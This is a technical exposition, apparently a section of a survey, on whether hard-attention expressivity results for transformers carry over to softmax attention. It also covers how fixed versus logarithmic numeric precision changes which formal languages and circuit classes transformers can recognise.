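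Later work gives evidence both for and against substituting hard attention for softmax. Jerad and colleagues note that with fixed precision and no positional encodings, softmax and average hard attention recognise the same languages, which supports the substitution in that setting without relying on weight growth. However, in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, Chiang and Cholak (2022) found that trained transformers can fail on longer strings when the task requires attention to a single position, such as checking whether the first bit is a 1. Hard attention would not have this problem. With softmax, if the right position's attention score is 8 higher than every other position's, it gets 97% of the weight among 100 positions but only 23% among 10,000.

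## Checking whether a hard-attention result carries over to softmax

A hard-attention construction carries over to softmax if softmax can approximate each of its attention heads closely enough. A hard-attention impossibility result does not carry over, because softmax may be able to do more than hard attention even if it can do everything hard attention can. Both points depend on how much weight softmax gives to positions without the highest attention score.

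### How large the score gap must be

Suppose one position scores γ higher than the other n − 1 positions, which all have the same score. Softmax does not change if the same number is subtracted from every score, so let the rivals score 0 and the winner γ. Each rival then contributes e⁰ = 1 to the sum of exponentials, and the winner's weight is

e^γ / (e^γ + n − 1).

For γ = 10, e^γ is about 22,026. Among 1,000 positions, the highest-scoring one gets 22,026/23,025, or about 0.96, of the weight. Among 100,000 positions, it gets 22,026/122,025, or about 0.18.

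If all the rivals have equal scores, keeping their combined weight to at most ε requires a gap of at least ln((n − 1)(1 − ε)/ε), which is slightly less than ln(n/ε). For ε = 1%, that is 11.5 at 1,000 positions, 16.1 at 100,000 and 20.7 at ten million. Each tenfold increase in length or tenfold reduction in ε adds about 2.3 to the required gap. Equal rivals are the worst case, since a lower-scoring rival gets less weight. *Sessa* (2026) proves a lemma that holds for any rival scores, in which the winner gets at least 1 − ε of the weight whenever the gap is at least ln((n − 1)/ε).

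A model with fixed parameters may be unable to provide even logarithmic growth. In *Softmax is not Enough (for Sharp Size Generalisation)*, Veličković, Perivolaropoulos and colleagues (2024) prove that if the input vectors come from a finite set, the scores stay within fixed limits at every length n. If the highest and lowest scores differ by at most δ, no position can get more than e^δ/n of the weight, so every head's attention eventually spreads out as n grows. They also trained a single head to find the largest item in sets of up to 16. It focused sharply on the right item at those sizes, but its attention spread out on larger sets.

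They then measured δ in Gemma 2B and 7B on a code file of about 4,000 tokens. Across heads, δ averaged 5.7 in the 2B model and 5.8 in the 7B model, with maximums of 14.8 and 32.7. When δ is 5.7, no token among 4,000 can get more than about 7% of the attention weight, while a δ of 14.8 allows more than 99%. So on this file, the typical head could not put most of its weight on one token, but the heads with the largest δ could.

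### Why impossibility results do not transfer

Hahn's proof for unique hard attention depends on heads giving most input bits a weight of exactly zero, which softmax never does. If one bit outscores everything else by 10, the other positions together still get 4% of the weight at 1,000 positions and 82% at 100,000. The AC0 proof by Hao and colleagues similarly fails for softmax because it needs each head to copy a single vector.

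The conclusions fail too: softmax can compute MAJORITY, and Chiang and Cholak constructed a softmax transformer that computes PARITY.

An impossibility result for hard attention carries over to softmax only if the reverse simulation also holds, meaning that hard-attention models can reproduce any softmax model. Unique hard attention cannot do this, because it cannot compute MAJORITY and softmax attention can. Average hard attention can in some settings, such as the models with added filler tokens that Svete, Merrill and colleagues (2026) study in *Revisiting Padded Transformer Expressivity*. Without such a simulation, a limit on softmax attention has to be proved directly.

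### The obstacle to copying constructions

Hahn proved a separate lemma about softmax attention. If the parameters do not depend on n, the position encodings are bounded, and the functions applied at each position are Lipschitz-continuous (they magnify differences by at most a constant factor), then changing one input symbol changes the output by at most a constant divided by n.

When attention scores are bounded, softmax gives each position at most C/n of the weight, where n is the input length and C is a constant. After one layer, changing one input symbol has a large effect on the vector at its own position but moves every other vector by only about 1/n. The same holds in the next layer, because the position with the large change again gets a weight of about 1/n and the other positions contribute only their small changes. With a fixed number of layers, the constant grows but the effect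 on the other positions still shrinks in proportion to 1/n.

Softmax can still recognise a language by the sign of its output, as Chiang and Cholak show with FIRST, the language of bit strings that start with a 1. In their construction, every position except the first has a value of exactly zero, so weight on the other positions shrinks the output but doesn't change its sign. With a gap of 10 and 100,000 positions, the output is about ±0.09.

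Training is unlikely to produce exact zeros, so the analysis also covers a version in which every position contributes its own bit. This version is reliable only when the first position has more than half the weight, which requires a gap γ > ln(n − 1) for a string of length n. With a gap of 10, it wrongly rejects a 1 followed by zeros once the string is longer than about 22,000 symbols.

Shrinking differences also make it hard to stack layers. If one layer should output 0 or 1 but instead outputs 0 or 0.00001, the next layer cannot use the result as a yes or no. *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* lists four ways to avoid this, each dropping a condition of Hahn's lemma.

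| Remedy | How it helps | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Length-dependent temperature | Multiplies all scores by a factor that grows with n | Standard attention has no such factor, and some constructions need an enormous one |
| Rounding | Removes small errors before they spread | A feed-forward network that rounds finely must grow with n; low-precision arithmetic also removes small weights that matter |
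| Layer normalisation with ε = 0 | Magnifies tiny differences to full size | Implementations set ε above zero |
| Unbounded position encodings | Put large numbers such as n into the queries or keys | Sine and cosine encodings stay between −1 and 1 |

**Temperature.** Softmax with temperature τ divides every score by τ before taking exponentials, so a low temperature widens the gaps between scores. Chiang and Cholak multiply the scores by log n, which turns a gap of c into c log n and gives the highest-scoring position a weight of n^c/(n^c + n − 1). With c = 2, this weight is 0.999 at 1,000 positions and rises with length.

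In their experiments, standard transformers trained on FIRST with strings of length 10 did hardly better than chance at length 1,000, while those with the log n factor reached perfect accuracy. In English-to-Vietnamese translation, the factor raised the BLEU score, a measure of translation quality, from 11.4 to 12.4 when they trained on short sentences and tested on long ones, but it made no significant difference when the lengths matched. A later variant, Scalable-Softmax, multiplies the scores by s log n and lets each head learn its own s. *Most Transformer Modifications Still Do Not Transfer at 1-3B* (2026) tests this variant along with other modifications.

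If the arithmetic rounds e^(−γ/τ) to zero, softmax exactly equals average hard attention, as Yang and colleagues point out in their cookbook. With 16 bits after the binary point, a gap of 12 below the top score is enough, however many lower-scoring positions there are. Floating-point formats can represent much smaller numbers, so in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, the gap would have to be around 90.

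A feed-forward network can also do the rounding, but rounding to p bits with ℓ layers of width m requires (2m)^ℓ ≥ 2^p. With two layers, rounding to 20 bits, enough to number a million positions, requires at least 512 units per layer.

Yang and colleagues note that layer normalisation rescales the whole vector, so a construction that uses it to magnify one small entry must first clip all the other entries to the same small size. If the ε in layer normalisation is above zero, Hahn's lemma applies again once n is large enough.

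### Simulating unique hard attention

*Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* proves that softmax transformers can simulate every masked unique hard attention transformer that has no positional encodings, and can therefore recognise every star-free language. The same weights work for every input length n. The softmax transformer needs a temperature of 1/n and positional encodings that contain i/n and (−1)^i, or it can keep the ordinary temperature if the encodings also contain n.

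The main difficulty is tie-breaking. Suppose a head should find the most recent position that satisfies some condition. After division by the temperature, the construction's score for position j is 6n + 3j if the position matches and 3j if it does not. In a string of 100 tokens with matches at positions 40 and 70, position 40 scores 720, position 70 scores 810, and the last token, which does not match, scores 300.

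A match outscores a non-match because 6n always exceeds 3j. Among matches, each step to the left lowers the score by 3, so a match one step left of the rightmost match gets e⁻³, or 5%, of its weight, and a match two steps left gets 0.25%. These shares add up to little more than 5% however many matches there are, so the rightmost match keeps about 95% of the weight at any length.

The output is therefore within ¼ of the correct 0 or 1. A feed-forward network then computes 2ReLU(x − ¼) − 2ReLU(x − ¾), which is exactly 0 for x up to ¼ and exactly 1 for x from ¾ to 1. Each layer starts from exact values, so errors do not build up with depth.

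This requires very large scores. At 100,000 tokens, a match adds 600,000 to the score, while the largest spread Veličković and colleagues measured was 32.7. The theorem shows that softmax can do this in principle, but it is not a plausible description of what trained heads do.

The general construction also needs some heads that attend to later positions. A decoder can attend only to earlier positions and cannot use the text's final length, so it needs a different tie-breaker, −1/j. Neighbouring values of 1/j differ by only about 1/j², so the temperature at position i has to be 1/i², which multiplies the scores by a million at position 1,000.

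### Simulating average hard attention

The same paper has two results for average hard attention. The first covers the temporal logic with counting described earlier. Attention produces averages, so a head that counts the ones among i positions returns k/i rather than the count k. The construction recovers k with a second head whose score for position j is proportional to (2kj − j²)/i. This score is highest at j = k, so the head attends to that position and returns its number.

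The next-highest attention scores are only 1/i below the maximum, so the model again needs a temperature of about 1/n. It also needs encodings that contain i and i², so the temperature does not remove the need for unbounded encodings here. The model recovers the count accurately enough for comparisons to give exact yes-or-no answers.

The second result covers average hard attention transformers in general. It keeps all the parameters and replaces the attention rule with softmax at a low temperature. For any single input, the output clearly approaches that of the original model as τ goes to zero, but this alone does not show how low τ must be. The theorem shows that it is enough for 1/τ to be on the order of

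(1/γ) log(n·x/γ),

where γ is now the smallest gap between a highest score and any lower one over all inputs of length n, and x is the largest entry in the input vectors (or 1, if that is larger). The output can then be as close to the original as any chosen inverse power of n.

The gap is always positive because each length has finitely many inputs, but it can be tiny. A known construction for the flip-flop task has a gap of 1/n, and one for balanced brackets of several types has a gap on the order of 1/n³. For the brackets, 1/τ is on the order of n³ log n, or about seven billion at 1,000 tokens, ignoring constant factors that grow exponentially with depth.

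This simulation is only approximate, so whether it preserves a model's answers depends on the acceptance criterion. The MAJORITY construction from earlier has a margin of at least 1/(2n) on odd-length strings, so an error of 1/(4n) leaves its answers unchanged. A model that rejects a string by outputting exactly zero has no margin, so any positive error turns the rejection into an acceptance.

### One model for all lengths, or one for each

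In these theorems, the weight matrices are the same for every input length n, but the temperature or the positional encodings may depend on n. Svete and colleagues treat the temperature as a parameter, so in their terms a softmax model whose temperature depends on n is a family of models, one for each length. They also require the family to be L-uniform.

For such families, they prove that softmax with logarithmic precision can exactly reproduce the output of any average hard attention family. Scores with b bits after the binary point are either equal or at least 2^(−b) apart. Given this minimum gap, the proof chooses a temperature low enough that the error in each layer is less than half the spacing between representable numbers, so rounding restores the exact value.

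*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* describes it as unclear whether a single softmax model can simulate average hard attention at all lengths. This affects how the theorem of Pérez and colleagues applies to softmax. According to the paper, converting the standard hard-attention simulations of Turing machines to softmax requires scaling the parameters by a factor that depends on the context length. The paper identifies only one Turing-completeness result for a fixed softmax model, and that model takes exponentially more steps than the machine it simulates.

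For a model with a maximum context length N, one member of the family is enough. For heads that retrieve a 0 or 1 from a single position, Yang and colleagues keep the error at or below ¼ by multiplying the queries by ln(8N)/γ, where γ is the gap. With γ = 1, the factor is 13.6 for 100,000 tokens and 15.9 for a million. The factor therefore grows slowly with N if the gap is constant, and whether it is constant depends on how the construction encodes positions.

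| Encoding used to look up position q | Smallest gap | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| One coordinate per position | 1 | Vectors of length N |
| Nearly orthogonal vectors | ½ | Vectors of length proportional to log N |
| The numbers j and j² | 1 | Entries as large as N² |
| Position normalised by layer normalisation | About 2/q⁴ | Scores need enormous magnification |

The last encoding appears in well-known simulations of Turing machines. At position 1,000, its gap is about two trillionths, so the scores must be multiplied by more than a trillion.

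*The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* avoids this by restricting the entries of queries and keys to −1, 0 and 1. Unequal dot products then differ by at least 1, so the queries and keys need scaling by only about (log N)^(3/4), but the model's depth and width grow with log N.

### Why exact ties are fragile

A low temperature magnifies small differences between scores, just as weight growth does. If two scores should tie but one is 0.001 too high, a temperature that multiplies scores by 10,000 turns the difference into 10. The position with the higher score then gets 99.995% of the attention.

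Lowering the temperature therefore suppresses the losers but also breaks up the ties. If every score is within ε of its correct value, *Simulating Hard Attention Using Soft Attention* bounds the total error in the weights by

2n·e^(−γ/τ) + 4ε/τ.

With 1,000 positions and a gap of 0.01, multiplying the scores by 1,500 reduces the first term to about 0.0006. To keep the second term below 0.001, the scores must then be accurate to within about 0.00000017, much finer than the spacing of 16-bit numbers near 1.

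The general theorem still holds because it assumes exact arithmetic, so the score errors come only from earlier softmax layers. These errors shrink exponentially as the temperature τ falls, much faster than the factor 1/τ grows. Rounding errors do not shrink with the temperature.

Ties are safe in the MAJORITY construction, where every score is zero for any input and temperature. They are also safe if all the tied positions carry the same value, as in the constructions with entries −1, 0 and 1, because the output is then the same however softmax divides the weight. Ties are unsafe when the model computes the tied scores in different ways and they are equal only if every earlier step is exact.

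Replacing softmax with hard attention in a trained model can also cause errors. Veličković and colleagues point out that a head sometimes gives its highest score to the wrong item. Hard attention then discards the right item, which softmax would still have given some weight.

### What to look for in the proof

An impossibility result for hard attention does not by itself apply to a softmax model. Establishing the same limit for softmax requires either a theorem about softmax or an equivalence between hard and softmax attention that covers the same precision, positional encodings and intermediate tokens.

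If the result is a construction, check these features:

1. **The gap.** If it stays constant as n grows, scaling the scores by about log N is enough up to length N. If it shrinks like a power of n, the scaling factor must usually grow like a power of n too, and the construction is poor evidence about trained models.
2. **Ties.** Accept them if the scores are equal for every input by design, or if the tied positions carry equal values. Otherwise, check that the arithmetic is accurate enough to preserve them.
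3. **Intermediate values.** If each layer should produce one of a few values, such as 0 or 1, a small feed-forward network can remove the error. If the values can be arbitrary fractions, the error passes to the next layer.
4. **The source of sharpness.** Find out whether the softmax version relies on a temperature that changes with length, unbounded encodings, rounding or ε = 0, and whether the real model has that feature. If it has none of them, rely on the construction only up to a stated maximum length, or accept a margin that shrinks as the input grows.

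## Checking the precision assumption: fixed and logarithmic

The precision assumption can reverse the ranking of attention types by expressivity. Softmax attention can compute MAJORITY, which no unique hard attention transformer can, but only if the number of bits of precision grows with input length. With a fixed number of bits and rounding after every addition, softmax attention cannot compute MAJORITY, and in one standard model it recognises fewer languages than rightmost unique hard attention.

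### Where adding one stops working

A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant bits and an exponent. The bfloat16 format has eight significant bits, so it can represent every whole number up to 256, but only even numbers just above that. The sum 256 + 1 lies halfway between 256 and 258, and the usual rule for ties rounds it to 256. If a program repeatedly adds 1 to a total in bfloat16, the total therefore stops increasing at 256.

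| Format | Significant bits | Adding ones stalls at |
|---|---|---|
| bfloat16 | 8 | 256 |
| Half precision | 11 | 2,048 |
| Single precision | 24 | 16,777,216 |

Suppose a softmax head runs the MAJORITY construction on 1,000 bits, of which 300 are ones. All scores are zero, so every exponential is 1. To compute its average, the head can keep running totals of the exponentials times the values and of the exponentials alone, then divide the first total by the second. In single precision the result is 300/1,000 = 0.3, and the model correctly rejects. In bfloat16 both totals stop growing at 256, so the result is 1 and the model accepts. Attention code often keeps its running totals in single precision even when the other numbers have 16 bits, which delays this problem until about 16.8 million tokens.

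Attention weights of 1/n also round to zero in fixed-point arithmetic once n is large enough. In floating point, they stay nonzero for much larger n. Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *A Logic for Expressing Log-Precision Transformers*, estimate that the limit is about 10⁸ tokens in half precision and more than 10⁴⁰ in bfloat16, but only about 2,000 in an 8-bit format.

The bfloat16 format can store a weight of about 1/1,000,000 but cannot represent every integer up to 1,000. In floating point, a weight of 1/n needs an exponent of magnitude about log n, which takes only about log log n bits to write, while an exact count up to n takes about log n bits. For a million tokens, that is 5 bits for the exponent's magnitude and 20 bits for the count. Theorists who want a model to count exactly at every input length therefore let the precision grow with log n, which also gives the model enough bits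 to identify any position.

### Why logarithmic precision keeps softmax inside TC0

Merrill and Sabharwal (2022), in *The Parallelism Tradeoff*, proved that softmax transformers with logarithmic precision recognise only languages in L-uniform TC0. They assume that every intermediate value has on the order of log n bits and that each feed-forward network can be computed with memory proportional to the size of its input. The proof also requires the model to answer without first generating intermediate tokens.

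Like the proof for average hard attention, this proof replaces each operation in a layer with a threshold circuit of constant depth. Softmax makes this harder because the circuits must also compute exponentials and add numbers with very different exponents. *Transformers with softmax attention*, a chapter of 2024 course notes, gives a version of the argument for numbers of the form m·2^e, where m and e are integers with on the order of log n bits each.

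1. **Operations on two numbers.** Adding, multiplying, dividing or comparing two numbers involves only about log n input bits, so a circuit can do it by brute force, as in the AC0 proof.

2. **Exponentials.** To compute e^x, split it into a power of two and a remainder: e^x = 2^k·e^r, where k is a whole number and r lies between 0 and ln 2, about 0.69. The power of two just changes the exponent. For e^r, add the first p terms of the series 1 + r + r²/2 + r³/6 + ..., where p is the number of bits of precision. The error is then less than 1/2^(p−1). For example, e¹⁰ = 2¹⁴·e^0.2959, and the first five terms of the series already give about 22,026, which is correct to the nearest whole number.

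3. **Sums of n numbers.** Before adding numbers with different exponents, the circuit has to rewrite them with a common exponent. Using the largest exponent can destroy the answer. Suppose m has 50 bits and the sum is 1 − 1 + 2^(−100). Relative to the first two terms, the third rounds to zero, so the computed sum is 0. The proof uses the smallest exponent instead, which turns the three terms into the whole numbers 2¹⁰⁰, −2¹⁰⁰ and 1. Their exact sum is 1, and multiplying by 2^(−100) gives the right answer.

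4. **The weighted average.** Divide each exponential by the sum of all of them, multiply by the values, and add up the results as in step 3.

5. **All layers.** Stacking a fixed number of such layers keeps the depth constant.

Logarithmic precision matters most in step 3. An exponent with c·log n bits is at most about n^c, so each rewritten number has polynomially many bits, and threshold circuits can add n such numbers in constant depth. If the exponents had on the order of n bits, the rewritten numbers would have exponentially many bits, and the proof would need a different method. The circuits need threshold gates because of these sums, as with average hard attention.

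The bound does not rule out MAJORITY or PARITY, since both are in TC0. If L-uniform TC0 differs from P, as almost everyone expects, the bound does rule out some harder problems. One is deciding whether an arbitrary context-free grammar generates an arbitrary string. Another is deciding whether a set of Horn clauses, which are simple if-then rules, can all be true together.

### A logic with majority votes

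Merrill and Sabharwal's paper on logic tightens the bound to DLOGTIME-uniform TC0 and restates it in logic, which is easier to read than a circuit. For every softmax transformer with logarithmic precision, there is a sentence of first-order logic with majority quantifiers that is true of exactly the strings the transformer accepts.

First-order logic has the quantifiers ∃i, "for some position i", and ∀i, "for every position i". The new quantifier Mi means "for at least half of positions i". Sentences can also include comparisons between positions, addition of positions and tests of the bits of a position number. MAJORITY can be written as ¬Mi.0(i), which is true if fewer than half the positions hold a zero.

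Strings of *a*s followed by the same number of *b*s take three conditions:

- Mi. a(i): at least half the symbols are *a*s.
- Mj. b(j): at least half the symbols are *b*s.
- ¬∃k,l. (a(k) ∧ b(l) ∧ l < k): no *b* comes before an *a*.

The first two conditions both hold only if exactly half the symbols are *a*s. The string *aaabbbbb* fails the first condition because only three of its eight symbols are *a*s, and *baaaabbb* fails the third.

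Every such transformer can be translated into a sentence of this logic, but Merrill and Sabharwal believe that many sentences cannot be translated into such a transformer. Expressing a task in this logic therefore doesn't show that a transformer can solve it. The theorem is useful for proving what these transformers cannot do. For example, it shows, without relying on an unproved conjecture, that they cannot compute the permanent of a matrix of zeros and ones, which is the number of ways to choose one 1 from each row so that no two share a column.

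The same paper also shows that, because integer division is among the hardest problems this logic can define, the entire computation of any such transformer reduces to one division of two large whole numbers. The transformer's answer is a particular bit of the quotient.

### Fixed precision: only the past

With a constant number of bits of precision, the upper bound drops from TC0 to AC0. Svete and colleagues credit the connection to AC0 partly to 2024 work by Zhiyuan Li and co-authors, who used arithmetic that rounds after every addition. The bound still holds if the model has positional encodings and its vectors grow in proportion to log n. Since neither PARITY nor MAJORITY is in AC0, no softmax transformer of this kind can compute either one for every input length.

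Li and Cotterell (2025), in *Characterizing the Expressivity of Transformer Language Models*, study softmax transformers with fixed precision, a strict causal mask, no positional encodings and an answer computed at an end marker. They prove that these models recognise exactly the languages definable in a temporal logic whose only temporal operator is "past", written ◇. The formula ◇ψ is true at a position if ψ was true at some earlier position.

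This logic can express "the string starts with *b*" as ◇(Q_b ∧ ¬◇true), meaning that some earlier position holds a *b* and has nothing before it. It cannot express "the last symbol was a *b*", because it cannot single out the most recent position. The stronger operator "since", which rightmost unique hard attention can compute, can single out that position.

Whether a language belongs to the class depends on whether its smallest finite automaton can ever return to a state after leaving it. If it can, the language is outside the class. For example, "ends with *b*" is outside the class because its automaton has to switch back and forth between states depending on whether the last symbol was *b*.

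| Strings that... | Softmax, fixed precision | Rightmost unique hard |
|---|---|---|
| start with *b* | Yes | Yes |
| contain an *a* and, anywhere later, a *b* | Yes | Yes |
| end with *b* | No | Yes |
| contain *ab* with nothing in between (alphabet of three or more letters) | No | Yes |
| repeat *ab* any number of times | No | Yes |
| contain an odd number of ones | No | No |
| contain more ones than zeros | No | No |

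Both columns assume a strict causal mask and no positional encodings.

One direction of the proof turns a transformer into formulas. As in the proof for star-free languages, there are finitely many possible vectors, and a formula can describe when each one occurs. The only difficult parts are the two sums in softmax.

The first sum adds exponentials, which are never negative. In the arithmetic that Li and Cotterell use, the sum depends only on how many times each value occurs, up to some fixed threshold. They illustrate this with a number system containing only 0, 1 and infinity. The sum is 0 if every term is 0, 1 if exactly one term is 1 and the rest are 0, and infinity otherwise. The logic can count up to a threshold by nesting its operator. For example, ◇(ψ ∧ ◇ψ) is true if at least two earlier positions satisfy ψ.

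The second sum adds up the values multiplied by their weights. In this arithmetic, only a bounded number of weights can be positive, because the weights add up to about 1 and each positive weight is at least as large as the smallest representable positive number. A formula can therefore list all the possible combinations.

The other direction builds a transformer that computes ◇ψ. With fixed precision, a head can't do this by attending equally to all earlier positions where ψ is true and outputting 1 if there are any. If there are too many such positions, every weight rounds to zero and the head outputs 0.

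Li and Cotterell solve the problem with a second layer. Their example assumes the worst case, in which a head can attend to only one position before its weights vanish:

| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Position 4 | Position 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ψ is true | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| First head | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| ψ is true and first head gives 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second head, looking for ones in the previous row | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
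| Either head gives 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The first head is wrong at positions 4 and 5, where two earlier positions satisfy ψ. But this head marks only a few positions before it fails, so the second head never has too many to attend to. Combining the two heads gives the right answer everywhere.

### The ranking reverses

Li and Cotterell prove the ranking mentioned earlier for this setting: rightmost unique hard attention is strictly more expressive than softmax and average hard attention, which are equally expressive.

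Rightmost attention keeps its expressive power at fixed precision because it copies a single value with a weight of exactly 1, which leaves no sum to round. It can also select the later of two identical positions, whereas softmax without positional encodings gives both the same score and therefore the same weight.

At logarithmic precision, softmax attention can again average over the whole string, so it can compute MAJORITY, which unique hard attention cannot compute at any precision.

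Softmax attention is more expressive than hard attention under one common idealisation but not under another, and neither idealisation matches a real model exactly. Real models have a fixed number of bits, but Merrill and Sabharwal argue that growing precision describes them better, because attention in bfloat16 can spread over far more tokens than any context window contains. However, Li and Cotterell found that small transformers trained in single precision failed on the languages their theorem excludes, even at lengths where the attention weights were far from vanishing.

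### When the rounding happens

The rounding rule, which shares an entry with precision in the checklist, can also reverse a verdict.

Suppose a transformer uses fixed-point numbers with four bits before the binary point and four after it, and any result above the maximum of 15.9375 is replaced by that maximum. An attention head gives every position a score of 0, and assigns a value of +1 to each one in the input and −1 to each zero. It adds up the values, adds up the exponentials of the scores, and divides the first total by the second. The input is 100 ones followed by 20 zeros, so the correct answer for MAJORITY is to accept.

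- **Rounding once at the end.** The exact totals are 80 and 120. Both become 15.9375, the output is 1, and the model accepts.
- **Rounding after each addition.** The first total reaches 15.9375 after 16 ones and stays there. The 20 zeros then reduce it to −4.0625. The output is about −0.25, and the model rejects.

The first rule gives the right answer at every length. If there are more ones than zeros, the exact total is at least 1, so the output is at least about 0.06 after rounding. So a model whose numbers have only eight bits and a sign can compute MAJORITY, as long as its sums are exact. The AC0 bound shows that this is impossible under the second rule.

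The difference matters when comparing upper bounds that are all stated for fixed precision. According to Merrill and Sabharwal, in 2023 Chiang, Cholak and Pillay translated finite-precision transformers into a first-order logic with counting quantifiers. Describing a sum that stays exact until the end requires counting, because the result depends on how many positions hold each value. This logic can define MAJORITY, so the 2023 bound does not rule it out, while the AC0 bound does. Anyone who uses a fixed-precision bound to rule out a counting task should therefore check the rounding rule first.

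Rounding after every addition does not determine what happens when a number is too small to change a total. *A Compositional Theory of Causally Masked Transformers* (Nowak, Cotterell and Boumasmoud, 2026) analyses ordinary floating-point softmax, which adds terms from left to right. It proves that transformers with this softmax, fixed precision, a causal mask and no positional encodings recognise only star-free languages, which rules out PARITY and all other modular counting.

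The proof treats each running total as a small memory. Adding a number and rounding preserves order, so if one total is no larger than another, it is still no larger after the same addition. This means that if the head is given the same block of tokens repeatedly and the first block raises a total, no later block can lower it. Because the total can take only finitely many values, it eventually stops changing. It therefore cannot keep alternating between two values, as it would need to in order to distinguish odd from even.

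This upper bound is looser than the class that Li and Cotterell found, and the stalling of bfloat16 at 256 shows why. After 256 tokens with a score of zero, the total of the exponentials no longer changes, but the total of the values still can. Suppose the total of the values is now −1, 0 or 1:

1. A token with value 512 changes it to 512 in all three cases, because bfloat16 rounds 511 and 513 to 512.
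2. A token with value −512 then changes it to 0. The old content is gone.
3. A token with value 1 changes it to 1.

Steps 1 and 2 write a 0, and all three steps together write a 1. A token with value 0 leaves the memory unchanged. The head can therefore store the last value written to it, which the logic with only "past" cannot do.

Nowak and colleagues recover the smaller class by defining "sharp" softmax, which gives zero weight to any token whose exponential is too small to change the sum of the exponentials. They also consider heads that attend only to the previous token.

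| Attention, with fixed precision and no encodings | Languages it can recognise at most |
|---|---|
| Previous token only | Those decided by the last few symbols |
| Sharp softmax | Those definable with "past" only |
| Previous-token layers followed by sharp softmax layers | Those definable with "past" applied to short patterns of adjacent symbols |
| Ordinary left-to-right softmax | Star-free |

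These upper bounds hold for all such models. The matching constructions are less secure, because they assume that the parts of the transformer between attention heads can compute any function on the finite set of vectors. Real linear maps and feed-forward networks may not be able to compute the functions the constructions need.

Fixed-precision softmax attention is strictly weaker than rightmost unique hard attention in Li and Cotterell's arithmetic. In ordinary left-to-right floating point, it might be equally strong, but it cannot be stronger.

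The order of addition matters too. If sharp softmax adds terms from right to left instead of left to right, the class of languages it recognizes becomes its mirror image, which includes "ends with *b*" but not "starts with *b*". Attention code on graphics processors often adds terms in blocks, which neither order describes exactly, so I would not base a claim about a deployed model on this distinction.

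### Trading precision for depth and width

A transformer can make up for low precision with greater depth and width. *The Expressive Power of Low Precision Softmax Transformers with (Summarized) Chain-of-Thought* lets both grow with the logarithm of the context length. A softmax transformer of this size can recognise any regular language up to a chosen maximum length without writing intermediate tokens, even though its activations and attention weights are rounded.

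The construction combines neighbouring pieces of the input in pairs, as in the earlier solution to the cup problem. PARITY is a regular language, so the method covers it. This result does not contradict the AC0 bound, which assumes a constant number of layers.

The same paper compares ways to simulate a Turing machine for up to T steps with intermediate tokens. Each of the following designs has to let something grow with T:

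| Attention | Depth | Width | Bits per number | Number of parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average hard | Constant | Constant | log T | Constant |
| Softmax, wide | Constant | log T | Constant | T(log T)² |
| Softmax, deep and wide | log T | log T | log log T | (log T)³ |

All entries are orders of growth. The third design is the paper's own. It needs only a constant number of significant bits, so its growth in precision comes entirely from the exponent. According to the paper, this design stays correct under rounding to bfloat16 for contexts of up to about 10³⁸ tokens. The same kind of rounding can break earlier logarithmic-precision designs at small context lengths, even with 32-bit numbers.

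These designs suggest either adding bits or adding layers and width when a model fails on long contexts. The paper tests these remedies by training small transformers to solve Sudokus by writing out each step of a standard search procedure. Models that kept the whole search in context failed beyond a certain length. Making them larger clearly helped, but moving from 16-bit to 32-bit numbers made almost no difference. This is only one task with small models, but it is evidence against the number of bits being the usual bottleneck.

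### With padding, precision and depth decide

The results so far depend on the attention type, the width and the details of the arithmetic. Svete and colleagues show that much of this dependence disappears if the model can append filler tokens to the input before processing it. These tokens carry no information but give the model more positions at which to compute.

Without padding, a transformer has n positions, and each head compares at most n² pairs. A circuit in AC0 or TC0 may have n³ gates or more, so the transformer may be too small to evaluate it. With polynomially many filler tokens, the transformer can assign one position to each gate. For a 1,000-bit input and a circuit with n² gates, that takes a million filler tokens. The positional encodings record how the gates are connected, and attention passes each gate's result to the gates that take it as input.

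The precision determines which gates this method can evaluate. An AND gate only has to detect whether any of its inputs is zero, which takes a constant number of bits. A threshold gate has to count its inputs, which takes about log n bits. Svete and colleagues obtain the following exact equivalences, where ACᵈ and TCᵈ are the versions of AC0 and TC0 with circuits of depth on the order of (log n)ᵈ:

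| Depth | Bits per number | Width | Languages recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | Constant | From log n to polynomial | L-uniform AC0 |
| Constant | From log n to polynomial | From constant to polynomial | L-uniform TC0 |
| Layers repeated (log n)ᵈ times, d ≥ 1 | Constant | From log n to polynomial | DLOGTIME-uniform ACᵈ |
| Layers repeated (log n)ᵈ times, d ≥ 1 | From log n to polynomial | From constant to polynomial | DLOGTIME-uniform TCᵈ |

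Each row holds for both softmax and average hard attention. Once the precision reaches log n, neither more bits nor wider vectors add anything.

Higher precision can make up for smaller width, but not the reverse. Twenty one-bit numbers can distinguish a million positions, as can one 20-bit number. But attention sums each coordinate separately and never carries from one to the next, so adding coordinates does not help if each has too few bits to hold a count.

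More depth can make up for low precision. AC¹ contains NC¹, because a circuit of logarithmic depth with two-input gates is also an AC¹ circuit. A padded transformer with constant precision can therefore compute PARITY and MAJORITY, and even solve the cup problem, if it repeats its layers about log n times. Svete and colleagues conclude that a designer with a limited number of sequential steps should use only about log n of them for precision and the rest for repeating layers.

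The table depends on several conditions:

- **Padding.** The number of fillers may have to grow as any polynomial in n. The classes in the table are still upper bounds for models without padding, but Svete and colleagues conjecture that realistic unpadded models cannot recognise everything in AC0 or TC0.
- **Bits per token.** The precision multiplied by the width must be at least on the order of log n, so that the model can tell its positions apart. This is why the rows with constant precision require a width of at least log n. The models that Li and Cotterell study have too few bits per token, and nobody knows whether padding would make them stronger.
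- **Uniformity.** The models are L-uniform families, so their parameters, encodings and temperature may change with n. With one fixed set of parameters for all lengths, padded average hard attention with growing precision and constant depth still recognises exactly DLOGTIME-uniform TC0. As noted earlier, it is unclear whether a single softmax model can match that.
- **Arithmetic.** The proofs use fixed-point numbers and round after every operation. Some constructions even rely on the rounding to turn small differences into yes-or-no decisions. Svete and colleagues warn that the results, and especially the upper bounds, may not hold for floating point.

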